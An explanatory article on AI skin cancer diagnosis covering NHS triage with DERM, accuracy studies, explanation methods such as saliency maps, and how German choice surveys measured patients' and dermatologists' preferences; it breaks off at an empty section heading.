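# What patients and dermatologists want from AI skin cancer diagnosis: accuracy, explanation and human oversight

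## How AI assesses a skin lesion and what it can show for its answer

Skin cancer is the most common cancer in humans, and diagnosis begins with someone looking at the skin. Computer programs can now do part of this work by estimating from a photograph how likely a lesion (any spot, mole or patch that differs from the skin around it) is to be cancer. Hospitals in England use one to sort patients whom family doctors have referred, and there are also phone apps, devices for family doctors and tools for dermatologists. Researchers have asked patients, the public and doctors how accurate a program has to be before they would accept it, whether it must explain its answer, and whether a doctor has to stay involved.

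Melanoma arises in the pigment cells and is the skin cancer most likely to kill. Early melanoma can look like a nevus, or benign mole. Basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma are much more common and arise in the keratinocytes, the cells that make up most of the skin's outer layer. Squamous cell carcinoma sometimes spreads, while basal cell carcinoma usually stays where it started but can destroy tissue there.

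### From a worrying mole to a biopsy

Suppose a woman in England notices that a mole on her calf has darkened and grown. Her GP (general practitioner, or family doctor) looks at it and decides whether to refer her urgently to a hospital. If the GP does, the National Health Service (NHS) aims to diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days. In 2023/24 it missed that target for 120,000 of the more than 650,000 people on this pathway, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Only 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, the body that advises the NHS on new technology.

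At the hospital, a dermatologist examines the mole by dermoscopy, using a lighted magnifier that cuts reflection from the skin's surface. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the features this reveals: a network of pigment lines, globules and dots, streaks, blood vessels, and white or blue-grey areas. The dermatologist either recognises the overall pattern or scores the features by a rule such as ABCD (asymmetry, border, colour, differential structure). In many areas, a trained assistant photographs the mole and a dermatologist elsewhere judges the pictures on a screen, a practice called teledermatology.

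The dermatologist can then reassure the woman, monitor the mole for change, or remove it. If it is removed, a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope to settle the diagnosis. Some melanomas are very hard to recognise before this point. Pham and colleagues cite an analysis of 206 melanomas in which doctors could recognise only 40.8% of those found during monitoring from a single follow-up image. They could recognise the rest only by comparing that image with an earlier one of the same mole. Neither a doctor nor an AI can be expected to do much better on lesions like these from a single photograph.

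AI can enter at any of these steps. Before she sees anyone, the woman could try a phone app, though many apps lack strong clinical validation. Her GP could use a device. The US regulator has cleared one as an aid in primary care, which analyses how the lesion scatters light and takes no photograph (Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device*). The dermatologist could get a second opinion from a program such as Moleanalyzer pro, which its makers intend to help with the decision to biopsy a pigmented lesion. People still disagree about where such tools belong. An interview study, *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies* (2025), warns of spectrum bias: accuracy measured on one population of patients misleads when the tool is used on another. GPs and hospitals have different populations because GPs see mostly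 harmless spots and refer the worrying ones to hospital.

AI has its largest role in hospital triage. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, is used in teledermatology services. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens and upload the picture. DERM assigns one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, intra-epidermal carcinoma (cancer still confined to the outer layer), actinic keratosis (a pre-cancerous patch), atypical nevus, or benign. Patients with a benign label can be taken off the urgent pathway and advised to keep watching the spot. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, the pictures go to an NHS dermatologist. About a quarter of urgent lesions don't qualify for DERM, for instance because hair covers them or they are on the palms, the soles or a mucous membrane.

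Hospitals can have a clinician check the benign results, which the NHS calls a second read, or accept the AI's label without that check. NHS England advises sites to consider starting with the second read and to keep it for patients with black or brown skin. NICE's guidance allows DERM to be used for three years while evidence is gathered, and NICE left that recommendation unchanged in its March 2026 review. Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026), a company announcement, describes the regional rollout as the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history.

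### From a picture to a decision

The program receives a digital photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable settings. During training, software feeds it images that doctors have already diagnosed, compares each output with the known diagnosis, and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. Older systems are mostly convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image to detect edges and blobs, then combine these into larger patterns. Newer ones are often foundation models, which first learn the general regularities of skin images from a very large collection, mostly without diagnoses attached, and then adapt to a particular task with far fewer labelled examples. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced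 one such model, PanDerm, which learned from more than two million images from 11 institutions.

Either kind of network condenses the picture into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a raw score z for each possible diagnosis. The usual last step is to convert these scores with the formula p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all the diagnoses. The results are all positive and add up to 1. The woman's mole might come out as 0.80 nevus, 0.15 melanoma and 0.05 everything else.

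Someone has to decide how a score becomes a diagnosis. In several studies researchers set the threshold at 0.5, so a melanoma score of 0.15 would count as negative. DERM instead reports the more dangerous type when a lesion has features of more than one. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, give the example of a lesion with a 95% chance of being a harmless nevus and a 5% chance of being melanoma. The program may call it melanoma, which is safer but usually wrong. Each hospital trust can have this setting adjusted to the level of risk it will accept.

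Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it clears. In a hypothetical example, the same program assesses 1,000 lesions, 100 of them cancers, at a cautious threshold and at a stricter one.

| | Cautious threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 90% |
| Specificity | 70% | 85% |
| Cancers missed | 5 | 10 |
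| Harmless lesions flagged | 270 | 135 |
| Share of flagged lesions that are cancer | 26% | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 87.5% |

The stricter setting spares 135 people a false alarm but misses five more cancers, or one extra missed cancer for every 27 people spared. No calculation can settle whether that trade-off is acceptable. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is higher at the stricter setting because it gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed cancers and a percentage point of false alarms. Few patients would weigh them equally. Plain accuracy, the share of all lesions that the program gets right, is an even worse guide, because a program that called all 1,000 lesions harmless would score 90%.

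The results also depend on how common cancer is among the patients. At the 6% cancer rate of English urgent referrals, the cautious setting would miss 3 cancers in 1,000 lesions and flag 282 harmless ones, so only about one flagged lesion in six would be cancer. PROVE-AI, a study that Pham and colleagues review, also tested a cautious threshold, set in advance to catch 95% of melanomas. On 603 lesions, 95 of them melanomas, the program reached 96.8% sensitivity and 37.4% specificity, so it flagged roughly six in ten of the lesions that were not melanoma.

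Doctors also have thresholds, even if they are unwritten. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 100 studies, cited in the same review, experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy had 85.7% sensitivity and 81.3% specificity for melanoma. Inexperienced dermatologists had 78.0% sensitivity and 69.5% specificity. Primary care doctors had 49.5% sensitivity and 91.3% specificity, so they cleared about nine in ten harmless lesions but missed about half of the melanomas.

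### What a system can show for its answer

DERM gives the NHS dermatologist a label but, as Earnshaw and colleagues note, does not show how it was produced. Researchers have built several ways for AI to show more than a label.

One approach uses the criteria dermatologists already use. The system in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* (2025) first predicts which named features a lesion has, then bases its diagnosis on them. The features it predicted most often for nevi were uniform colour, well-defined borders, a regular pigment network and symmetry. For melanomas they were several colours, irregular borders, an atypical network and asymmetry. A doctor can check each feature against the image. If the system lists "symmetry" for a lesion it classifies as melanoma, the doctor has a reason to look again.

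Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation*, go further and measure the features. For asymmetry, their software flips the image of the lesion, adds up the differences between the original and its mirror image, and divides by the lesion's area. Border irregularity is the average curvature of the outline, and colour variation is the spread of hue, saturation and brightness. They left out the D of the ABCD rule, differential structure, because it would have needed detailed markings by specialists. A language model then receives the measurements, graded in five steps, along with matching descriptive phrases such as "blue-gray areas", and writes a short diagnostic report. The measurements come from a separate branch of the software, not from the classifier. They trained the system to bring the classifier's internal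 numbers closer to these measurements, but a report can still describe the mole correctly and give the wrong explanation for the classifier's score.

The most familiar form is the saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. The usual method, Grad-CAM, starts with the coarse grids A(k) from the network's last convolutional layer, each of which records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. It gives each grid a weight α(k), based on how strongly the score for the chosen diagnosis depends on that grid, and computes the weighted sum Σ α(k)A(k). It then sets negative values to zero and displays the rest as a heat map. These maps look persuasive but have known faults. A review, *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* (2026), reports that saliency maps are often noisy, that small changes to the image can alter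 them substantially, and that Grad-CAM may mark broad regions without picking out precise structures. A map can also show that the lower edge of a mole influenced the answer, but the doctor still has to guess what about the edge mattered.

A system can also support its answer by showing similar stored images. It finds the closest matches by comparing the list of numbers for the new lesion with the lists for the stored images. The method in *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models with Quantitative Skin Attributes* (2025) lets the search target a measurable property such as lesion area, so that the retrieved images resemble the new lesion in a way the doctor can name.

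The AI can also give a reliability score, which indicates how far the doctor should trust a particular answer. The score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the lesions that get 0.8 should turn out as predicted. *Morphology-guided attention networks for explainable skin cancer detection under clinical uncertainty* (2026) describes a system that estimates its uncertainty using Monte Carlo dropout. The software runs the same picture many times with random parts of the network switched off, and a wide scatter of answers marks a case to set aside. The uncertainty estimates differed clearly between the system's right and wrong answers.

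Asking a chatbot how sure it is works much less well. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) had three general-purpose models rate their confidence from one to five. The ratings were too high and essentially unrelated to how hard the case was. Dolphin and Knowles advise clinics not to rely on them.

All of this concerns a single answer about a single lesion. Testing whether a system generally relies on relevant structures requires a controlled comparison across many lesions. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* (2026) measured how much the most highlighted fifth of each saliency map overlapped with the lesion. The version first submitted concluded from this overlap that the network attends to the lesion. The paper later withdrew that conclusion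 because lesions in dermoscopic images are large and sit near the middle, so the same disc placed at the centre of every image also overlaps well. It now reports every result as a margin over the disc, since only that margin counts as evidence.

Even a good margin would show only which parts of the image the heatmap highlights. A stronger test alters the image, for example by covering the pigment network or a stray pen mark, and records whether the score changes. A clinic that buys a system because a few heatmap overlays look convincing has seen none of this evidence.

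### How accurate the systems are now

The field's founding studies reported that a network trained on 129,450 images matched board-certified dermatologists (Esteva and colleagues, 2017) and that another outperformed a group of 58 dermatologists (Haenssle and colleagues, 2018). Both studies used selected test images, and programs performed worse on more realistic ones. In a 2019 international challenge, the best program's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a set closer to the variety seen in clinics.

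The largest recent comparison, *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot and colleagues, 2026, *JAMA Dermatology*), assembled 1,117 cases with clinical and dermoscopic images, including rare and atypical lesions. Between March 2023 and August 2025, 652 physicians took 1,092 tests of 100 cases each. The study tested three programs on the same material: an older convolutional network and two versions of PanDerm. The main outcome was the share of lesions correctly diagnosed from nine categories. The table combines the study's abstract with figures from a news report, *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026).

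| Reader or program | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| Physicians with under 3 years | 68.2% |
| Physicians with over 10 years | 74.2% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photograph and patient data | 66.3% |

Given only dermoscopic images, PanDerm did better than the less experienced readers, matched those with 3 to 10 years of experience and did slightly worse than the experts. The participants' median age was 33, so the figure for all physicians reflects a young group. PanDerm did worse when given extra information, which is odd, since a patient's age and history help a doctor. Dolphin and Knowles found something similar with chatbots, where the best of their three models did worse on every measure once they added the patient's details.

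On the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant, PanDerm did better than the physicians overall. LaGrego reports a balanced accuracy of 0.82 against 0.65 and a specificity of 94% against 65%, though the experts had the highest sensitivity. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so these figures imply that PanDerm's sensitivity was about 70%. At that threshold it would miss about three malignant lesions in ten, far more than a screening service would accept. Its scores still separated the two groups well. The area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, was 0.91, against 0.78 for the physicians' consensus. A lower threshold would therefore catch more cancers but also produce more false alarms.

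Results are more mixed when AI is tested on real patients as they arrive. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, pooled 11 such studies. AI had 80.9% sensitivity and 75.6% specificity for melanoma, against 78.6% and 75.3% for dermatologists, but AI sensitivity ranged from 16.4% to 100%. In the three studies where AI and dermatologists judged the same lesions, AI had higher specificity and similar or lower sensitivity. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* (2025) describes a 2024 German multicentre trial with the opposite pattern, in which AI had higher sensitivity than dermatologists (92.1% against 73.4%) but lower specificity (67.3% against 82.8%). Much of this disagreement probably comes from where each team set its threshold. The evidence is also narrow, since nine of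 the 11 pooled studies admitted only lesions that were already suspicious or pigmented, and every AI system in them was a convolutional network, an older type of model.

Doctors working with AI may do better than either alone, but the only prospective evidence in that review is a 2023 study with 38 melanomas. Reviewers disagree on its result. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues report a sensitivity of 91.9% for the assisted dermatologists, while *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* (2026) reports 100%, a difference of about three melanomas. In Yan and colleagues' reader study on stored images, PanDerm's support raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11%.

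Dolphin and Knowles tested a newer type of tool, general-purpose chatbots, on 78 sets of patients' own phone photographs, covering skin conditions of all kinds. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, named a condition that at least one of two dermatologists had also listed in 68.4% of comparisons, while a third dermatologist did so in 74.4%. The model and the third dermatologist performed equally on the strictest measure. The study used low- and mid-priced models, so its results are a lower bound on what AI could do.

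DERM's accuracy figures in routine use vary widely. In the studies NICE reviewed, its sensitivity for cancer was between 94% and 100%, but its specificity was above 70% in some and 45% in another. Earnshaw and colleagues followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital department in the North West of England, and compared its labels with the pathologist's diagnosis for those that were biopsied. DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 21%, compared with 88.5% and 61% for dermatologists. These figures don't describe the whole pathway. The specificity figures leave out the harmless lesions that everyone cleared, because those were never biopsied. The dermatologists' sensitivity counts only the first diagnosis on the request form, although they were worried enough about all of these lesions to send them for biopsy.

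DERM gave the exact diagnosis for 28.6% of the 318 biopsied lesions that had no earlier human review, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologists and 22.5% for the referring GPs. DERM's rate is roughly what we would expect from a system that tends to report the more dangerous possibility. In a further 311 cases, a dermatologist checked DERM's result remotely. Four lesions that DERM had labelled benign turned out to be cancers (one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas), which were found because the reviewer had referred the patients to a clinic.

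## How choice surveys work: a German survey on provider, price and waiting time

Choice surveys, also called conjoint surveys or discrete choice experiments, provide most of the evidence on how much patients would give up for a better test or for a doctor's presence, which accuracy figures do not measure. Respondents repeatedly choose between described options, and a statistical model uses their choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. One German survey is small enough to check by hand. In *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening*, Jagemann, Wensing and colleagues (2024) had people choose between skin cancer screenings that differed in who does the screening, what it costs and how long it takes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 choice surveys on medical AI in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*. The German survey had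 the fewest features, with three, while others had up to eight.

### Twelve choices each

The researchers, from a business school in Bielefeld, shared the link with contacts through WhatsApp and Instagram. They collected answers from 29 September to 20 October 2022, about six weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when probably few respondents had ever talked with an AI. Of the 383 people who opened the link, 220 did not finish. The researchers removed another 37, nearly all of them for answering several times, which left 126. Half of these were 29 or younger, and nearly half had a university degree. They took 4.7 minutes on average for the whole survey, which is less than 24 seconds per choice.

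Each respondent saw 12 choice sets, each describing three screenings, and had to pick one screening from each set. A hypothetical set might offer a physician in person for 25 euros after four weeks, a physician by teledermatology for free after a week, and an AI for 10 euros immediately. Someone who picks the AI may want the speed or may like AI, and a single choice cannot show which. Across all 1,512 choices, though, AI appears with both long and short waits and both high and low prices, so the model can estimate the effects of provider, price and waiting time separately.

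Each feature had four levels, or possible values, which makes 64 possible screenings and more than 41,000 possible sets of three. The team used commercial survey software, Conjointly, to generate the sets automatically. Some other surveys adapt later questions to a person's earlier answers. One of the four providers was "personalised AI". Longoni and colleagues had found in 2019 that people resist medical AI partly because they think it overlooks what is unique about them, and that they prefer a personalised version.

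### From choices to part-worths

The model assumes that each level has some value to a respondent, and that the value of a whole screening is the sum of the values of its three levels. It converts these sums into the chance that the respondent picks each option, using the same formula that turns a neural network's raw scores into probabilities. If one option scores 1 and the other two score 0, the respondent picks the first about 58% of the time. The remaining 42% allows for mistakes, whims and anything the description leaves out. The software finds the values of the levels that make the recorded choices most probable.

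According to Conjointly's *How to manually calculate partworth utilities*, the software estimates these values for each respondent and averages them. It then shifts the averages so that each feature's levels centre on zero, and divides them by the sum of the features' ranges, where a range is the gap between a feature's best and worst levels. The results are the part-worths in the table. The last two rows show each feature's relative importance, which is its share of the total range, first as calculated from the averages and then as reported in the study.

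| | Provider | Price | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best level | Physician in person: 0.21 | Free: 0.15 | Immediate: 0.10 |
| Second | Teledermatology: 0.005 | 10 euros: 0.06 | 1 day: 0.082 |
| Third | Personalised AI: −0.06 | 25 euros: −0.03 | 1 week: −0.004 |
| Worst level | AI: −0.15 | 40 euros: −0.18 | 4 weeks: −0.18 |
| Range | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Importance from the averages | 37% | 34% | 29% |
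| Importance as reported | 38.6% | 31.6% | 29.8% |

The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between levels of the same feature are meaningful. Orme (2019), in *Interpreting the Results of Conjoint Analysis*, gives the example of cars that do 30, 40 or 50 miles per gallon. The values must add up to zero, so the 30-mpg car gets a negative part-worth even if every buyer would be happy with it. Likewise, the −0.15 for AI shows that respondents liked it less than the other three providers, not that they found it unacceptable.

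Going from a physician in person to a physician at a distance lowers the preference weight by 0.205, and going from there to AI lowers it by another 0.155. More than half of the gap between the in-person physician and AI therefore comes from the move to a remote physician, and some of the apparent aversion to AI may be a wish to be seen in person. Personalising the AI raises its weight by 0.09, as much as removing a 10-euro charge. Respondents probably valued teledermatology slightly more than personalised AI, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (−0.01 to 0.02 for teledermatology, −0.08 to −0.04 for personalised AI), although Jagemann and colleagues conclude that respondents valued the two equally.

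### Adding the part-worths up

Adding the part-worths of an offer's features gives its total score. A physician who charges 10 euros and has a four-week wait scores 0.21 + 0.06 − 0.18 = 0.09. A free, immediate AI check scores −0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.10. These scores are nearly equal, so for the average respondent, the four-week wait and 10-euro charge roughly offset the advantage of seeing a physician.

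If the wait for the doctor falls to one week, the doctor's score rises to about 0.27, far above the AI's. Speed matters here only when the doctor's wait is long, since a one-day wait lowers the score by only 0.018 compared with no wait. With equal waits, even a doctor who charges 40 euros (0.03) scores slightly higher than a free AI (0.00).

These are averages, so a tie does not mean that each respondent would find the choice hard. Half of them might always choose the doctor and the other half always the quickest option. The values 0.10 and 0.09 also can't be converted into the share of people who would choose each offer, because the probability formula requires information about how consistently people chose, and the rescaling removed it.

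Orme discourages converting part-worths into money. In this survey, the part-worths differ by 0.33 between free and 40 euros and by 0.36 between AI and a physician, so having a physician instead of AI would be worth about 44 euros, more than any price in the survey. The result depends on which price step is used (here the third step, from 25 to 40 euros, has a larger effect per euro than the second), and it ignores what else is on offer. Orme prefers simulations, which set specific offers side by side, change one level at a time and estimate how the share choosing each offer changes.

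### Why importance depends on the levels

The reported importances differ slightly from those worked out from the averages because Conjointly calculates each respondent's importances first and then averages them. Orme recommends this order because averaging first can hide strong preferences. If half of the respondents love Coke and half love Pepsi, the average part-worths are tied and brand seems not to matter, although it decided every choice. In the German survey, the per-person calculation raises the importance of provider from 37% to 38.6% and lowers that of price from 34% to 31.6%. We would expect this if respondents disagreed about providers, with some ranking teledermatology or AI first, while nearly everyone preferred to pay less. Random error also contributes to the difference. It always produces some gap between a person's best and worst level, so the method tends to exaggerate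 the importance of features that hardly matter.

The levels that the researchers chose to offer have a much bigger effect. If they had left out the four-week wait, the values for waiting time would run from 0.10 to −0.004, a range of 0.104, and the total range would fall from 0.97 to 0.794. Even with the same patient preferences, waiting time's importance would drop from about 29% to about 13%, while provider's would rise to 45% and price's to 42%.

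The ranking of the features can also change. Without the physician in person, as could happen in a district that has no dermatologist, the provider range shrinks to 0.155. Provider would then fall from the most important feature to the least important, with 20% of the importance, compared with 43% for price and 37% for waiting time. Both calculations assume that respondents would value the remaining levels as before.

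Widening a feature's range can also raise its measured importance. In a worked example from Conjointly's *How to interpret partworth utilities*, the most expensive mobile phone plan costs 70 dollars a month. Adding one at 150 dollars would inflate the importance of price, because customers would avoid it. Adding levels between the extremes can have the same effect, but all three features in the German survey had four levels, so this didn't favor any of them.

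So "provider mattered more than waiting time" means only that switching from an AI to a physician in person changed these respondents' choices more than cutting a four-week wait to none. Any claim that accuracy matters more than explanation, or the reverse, also depends on the levels offered. If one study offers accuracies from 50% to 99% and another from 85% to 95%, accuracy will almost certainly look more important in the first. The worst and best levels are therefore the first thing to check, and importance percentages from studies with different features or levels cannot be compared.

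Provider is clearly the most important of the three factors, with a confidence interval of 35.3% to 41.6% for its importance. The intervals for price (29.0% to 34.0%) and waiting time (27.2% to 32.3%) overlap, so their order is uncertain.

### Why researchers don't simply ask

Choosing between two options makes respondents decide which features matter more to them. Rating each feature separately may be easier, but respondents can then call everything important. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, had 198 physicians in the Chinese province of Anhui choose between pairs of prescriptions for these medicines, which are factory-made preparations based on traditional Chinese medicine. The prescriptions differed in seven features, including safety for the fetus, efficacy and affordability for the patient. Safety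 for the fetus accounted for 71% of the total importance.

That 71% is partly due to the levels used, because the worst was a significant effect on the fetus, which few doctors would accept in exchange for anything. Choice surveys also make it harder for respondents to present themselves well, because no single answer openly shows that they care about money or distrust machines. The surveys can also include services that don't exist yet, which matters for AI.

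Forced-choice surveys don't measure how often people would reject every option. The physicians in Anhui could not answer that they would prescribe neither medicine, so, as Yao and colleagues point out, the results don't capture how often doctors would withhold treatment. The German respondents likewise had to pick one of three screenings. Someone who would never let an AI examine a mole still had to choose when a set contained only AI screenings, so the part-worths don't show how many people would rather skip screening.

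### What hypothetical choices can predict

The choices in the German survey were hypothetical, so nobody paid 40 euros or waited four weeks. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies that compared such choices with people's actual behaviour before or after the survey, and pooled ten of them. The surveys correctly predicted 89% of the people who took up a service such as a vaccination or a screening test, but only 52% of those who did not. The studies varied a great deal, and none concerned AI.

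Nor did any test whether people really give up as much of one feature for another as their answers imply, which is what researchers want to learn from part-worths. In a Dutch example from the same review, the model predicted that 58.5% of breast cancer patients would choose a hospital known for its superior quality of care, but 21.7% did. Most went to hospitals nearby. The review also found that surveys conducted in clinical settings predicted refusals better than surveys conducted elsewhere. A survey sent by WhatsApp to people who mostly have no suspicious mole falls into the second, weaker group.

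Checks on the quality of the answers would help. In *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics*, Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues (2025) review 1,279 health choice surveys published between 2018 and 2023 and complain that researchers too often neglect such checks. One simple check is to repeat a choice set with the options in reverse order and see whether the respondent picks the same option. Yao and colleagues did this and excluded everyone who switched. Jagemann and colleagues report no such test, though they removed repeat entries and one person who answered too fast.

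### The limits of the German survey

The survey's most obvious weakness is its sample. The respondents were acquaintances, or acquaintances of acquaintances, and Jagemann and colleagues write that the results probably apply to highly educated young adults and not to the general public. Skin cancer mostly affects older people. Older respondents gave more weight to the provider, so a sample closer in age to actual patients would probably have preferred the physician more strongly.

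That age effect is weak, however. The correlation was 0.21, so age accounts for about 4% of the variation between respondents, and it was the only clear result among the 15 correlations the researchers tested. Their table also shows positive correlations between age and the importance of all three features, which can hardly be right because each person's three importances add up to 100%. The text describes the link between age and price as inverse, so the table is probably missing a minus sign.

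The survey did not make clear whether "waiting time" meant the wait for an appointment or the wait for a diagnosis, and some participants contacted the researchers to ask. Others presumably chose one meaning themselves, so the 29.8% for waiting time combines two waits that patients may value very differently.

The survey's largest gap is that it does not show what respondents need an AI to offer. The options included no physician who works with AI, and they never stated how accurate the physician or the AI was or whether either would explain the result. Respondents had to make their own assumptions about accuracy and explanation. Someone who believed that AI misses more melanomas would have avoided it for that reason, and someone who expected it to give a diagnosis without an explanation may have avoided it for that. The −0.15 combines both motives with any plain dislike of machines, and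 the survey data cannot separate them.

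## A German survey that set accuracy against explanation

*Patients' and dermatologists' preferences in AI-driven skin cancer diagnostics* (Haggenmüller, Maron and colleagues, 2024) is another German survey, in which 178 patients and 115 dermatologists chose between hypothetical AI systems. These respondents did learn how accurate each system was and what it could explain. It was published as a letter in the *Journal of the American Academy of Dermatology*. Most of the authors work at the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) in Heidelberg or at university skin clinics.

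Explainability accounted for 27% of the weight in patients' choices and accuracy for 21%. Dermatologists gave more weight to accuracy (33%) than to explainability (20%). The patients' weights depend a good deal on which options the researchers offered, so they don't by themselves show that patients put explanation first.

### What respondents compared

The team took its features from a literature review and interviews. Patients and dermatologists both compared four of these features. Patients also compared which data an AI would use, and dermatologists also compared which question it would answer.

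| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Integration | Physician decides first, then always gets the AI's opinion; physician decides first and asks the AI only when in doubt; AI goes first and the physician decides on the basis of its answer |
| Explainability | AI shows its criteria (such as colour) and the image regions it used; criteria only; regions only; no explanation of single cases, but a clinical trial showed that the AI attends to biologically relevant structures; no explanation of single cases, and the trial could not show this |
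| Traceability | Physician and patient can understand and follow the assessment; only the physician can; neither can |
| Diagnostic accuracy | Better than the average dermatologist; equal; worse |
| Input data (patients only) | Images alone; images and facts about the lesion, such as its diameter; images and facts about the patient, such as age; all of these |
| Decision task (dermatologists only) | Benign or malignant; for or against biopsy; melanoma or nevus; melanoma, nevus or other; melanoma or not; melanoma, other skin cancer or benign |

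A physician makes the decision under all three forms of integration, so the results don't apply to autonomous use, such as in English hospitals that accept DERM's benign labels without a second read.

Explainability concerns what the system displays, while traceability concerns who can follow the result. A dermatologist may be able to follow a heat map that the patient cannot. At the two lowest levels of explainability, the system displays only an answer about the lesion. These levels differ only in whether a trial has shown that the AI generally relies on the right structures.

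### How an adaptive choice survey works

Unlike the Bielefeld survey, an adaptive choice survey uses each person's earlier answers to decide what to show next. For the method, the researchers cite *The Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint (ACBC) Technical Paper* (2014) by Sawtooth Software, the company that sells the software.

The respondent first builds an ideal product by picking a preferred level for each feature. Researchers can skip features with an obvious best level in this step, which would make sense for accuracy. The software then generates variants that differ from the ideal in a few features. For example, a patient who wants an AI that both patient and physician can understand will also see some that only the physician can understand and some that nobody can.

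Next, in the screening stage, the respondent sees about four variants per screen, usually over seven to nine screens, and marks each one as a possibility or not. After a few screens, the software looks for levels that the respondent has consistently avoided. For example, if a patient has turned down every AI that nobody can trace, the software lists that level, along with any others that fit the pattern, and asks whether one of them is completely unacceptable. If the patient picks that level, no later variant will have it. A similar question identifies levels that the respondent must have.

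In the last part, the respondent sees the remaining variants in groups of three and picks one from each group until only one variant is left. Fourteen variants would take about seven choices. The purpose is to collect trade-offs between options the respondent would consider, so the researchers care little about which variant is chosen in the end.

Sawtooth Software designed the method this way because many people don't weigh every feature. In one of its studies, with nine features, it could explain 85% of respondents' choices by assuming that each person looked at no more than four levels. Someone with a strict rule against untraceable AI doesn't add up part-worths, and a standard choice survey can miss that rule.

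People also tend to call something unacceptable when they merely dislike it. Sawtooth Software's *Sections and Flow for Adaptive CBC Surveys* explains that, for this reason, the software asks only about levels the respondent has already avoided and allows one answer per prompt. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An untraceable AI might appear in only about three of the first dozen variants, and each of those would probably differ from the patient's ideal in other ways too. A patient could reject all three for other reasons and then agree, when asked, that untraceable AI is unacceptable.

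### Hierarchical Bayes estimation

The software converts the answers from all three parts into choices so that one model can analyze them. Building the ideal product counts as one choice per feature, each screening answer as a choice between the variant and a threshold of acceptability, and each round of the final contest as an ordinary choice. Sawtooth Software has observed that people answer more consistently when building the ideal product than in the other two parts. The standard model doesn't account for this, but a more elaborate one that does has given nearly the same results.

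A patient in this survey might have given about 40 such answers, which is too few to reliably estimate the model's 13 separate values from one person alone. There are 13 because the patients' five features have 18 levels in total and the values within each feature must add up to zero.

Hierarchical Bayes estimation supplements each person's answers with information from everyone else's. It assumes that the part-worths of the whole group follow a bell curve around an average, and treats each person's estimate as a compromise between that average and the person's own answers. With a single value to estimate, the compromise would be:

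estimate = w × (value from own answers) + (1 − w) × (group average), where w = V / (V + E)

V is the variance between people, or how much they really differ, and E is the error variance of the value estimated from one person's own answers. If a patient's own answers give a value of 2.0 for a full explanation, the group average is 1.0 and w is 0.6, the estimate is 1.6. The more informative a person's answers are, the smaller E is and the less the group average affects the estimate.

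The software doesn't have the group's average or spread in advance, so it starts with a guess, estimates each person's values, recalculates the average and spread from them, and repeats this thousands of times. This method makes it possible to study as few as 115 dermatologists, but it pulls each person's estimates towards the average, so a group can look more uniform than it is.

Independent evidence on the method is fairly reassuring. *Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, a review for health services researchers, concludes that adaptive surveys come closer to how people make real choices. In *Comparing results of CBC and ACBC with real product selection* (2014), Chapman and Alford had the same people answer a standard and an adaptive survey about computer accessories, and got generally similar estimates. *Check out our new publication on (adaptive) choice-based conjoint analysis* (2024),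 a notice from the university in Magdeburg (OVGU), reports four experiments with 1,150 people on products from pizza to fitness trackers. Adaptive surveys predicted choices about as well as surveys in which respondents had a real stake in their answers. Neither comparison involved medical AI, and few people can judge an AI diagnosis as well as they can judge everyday products.

### What patients and dermatologists chose

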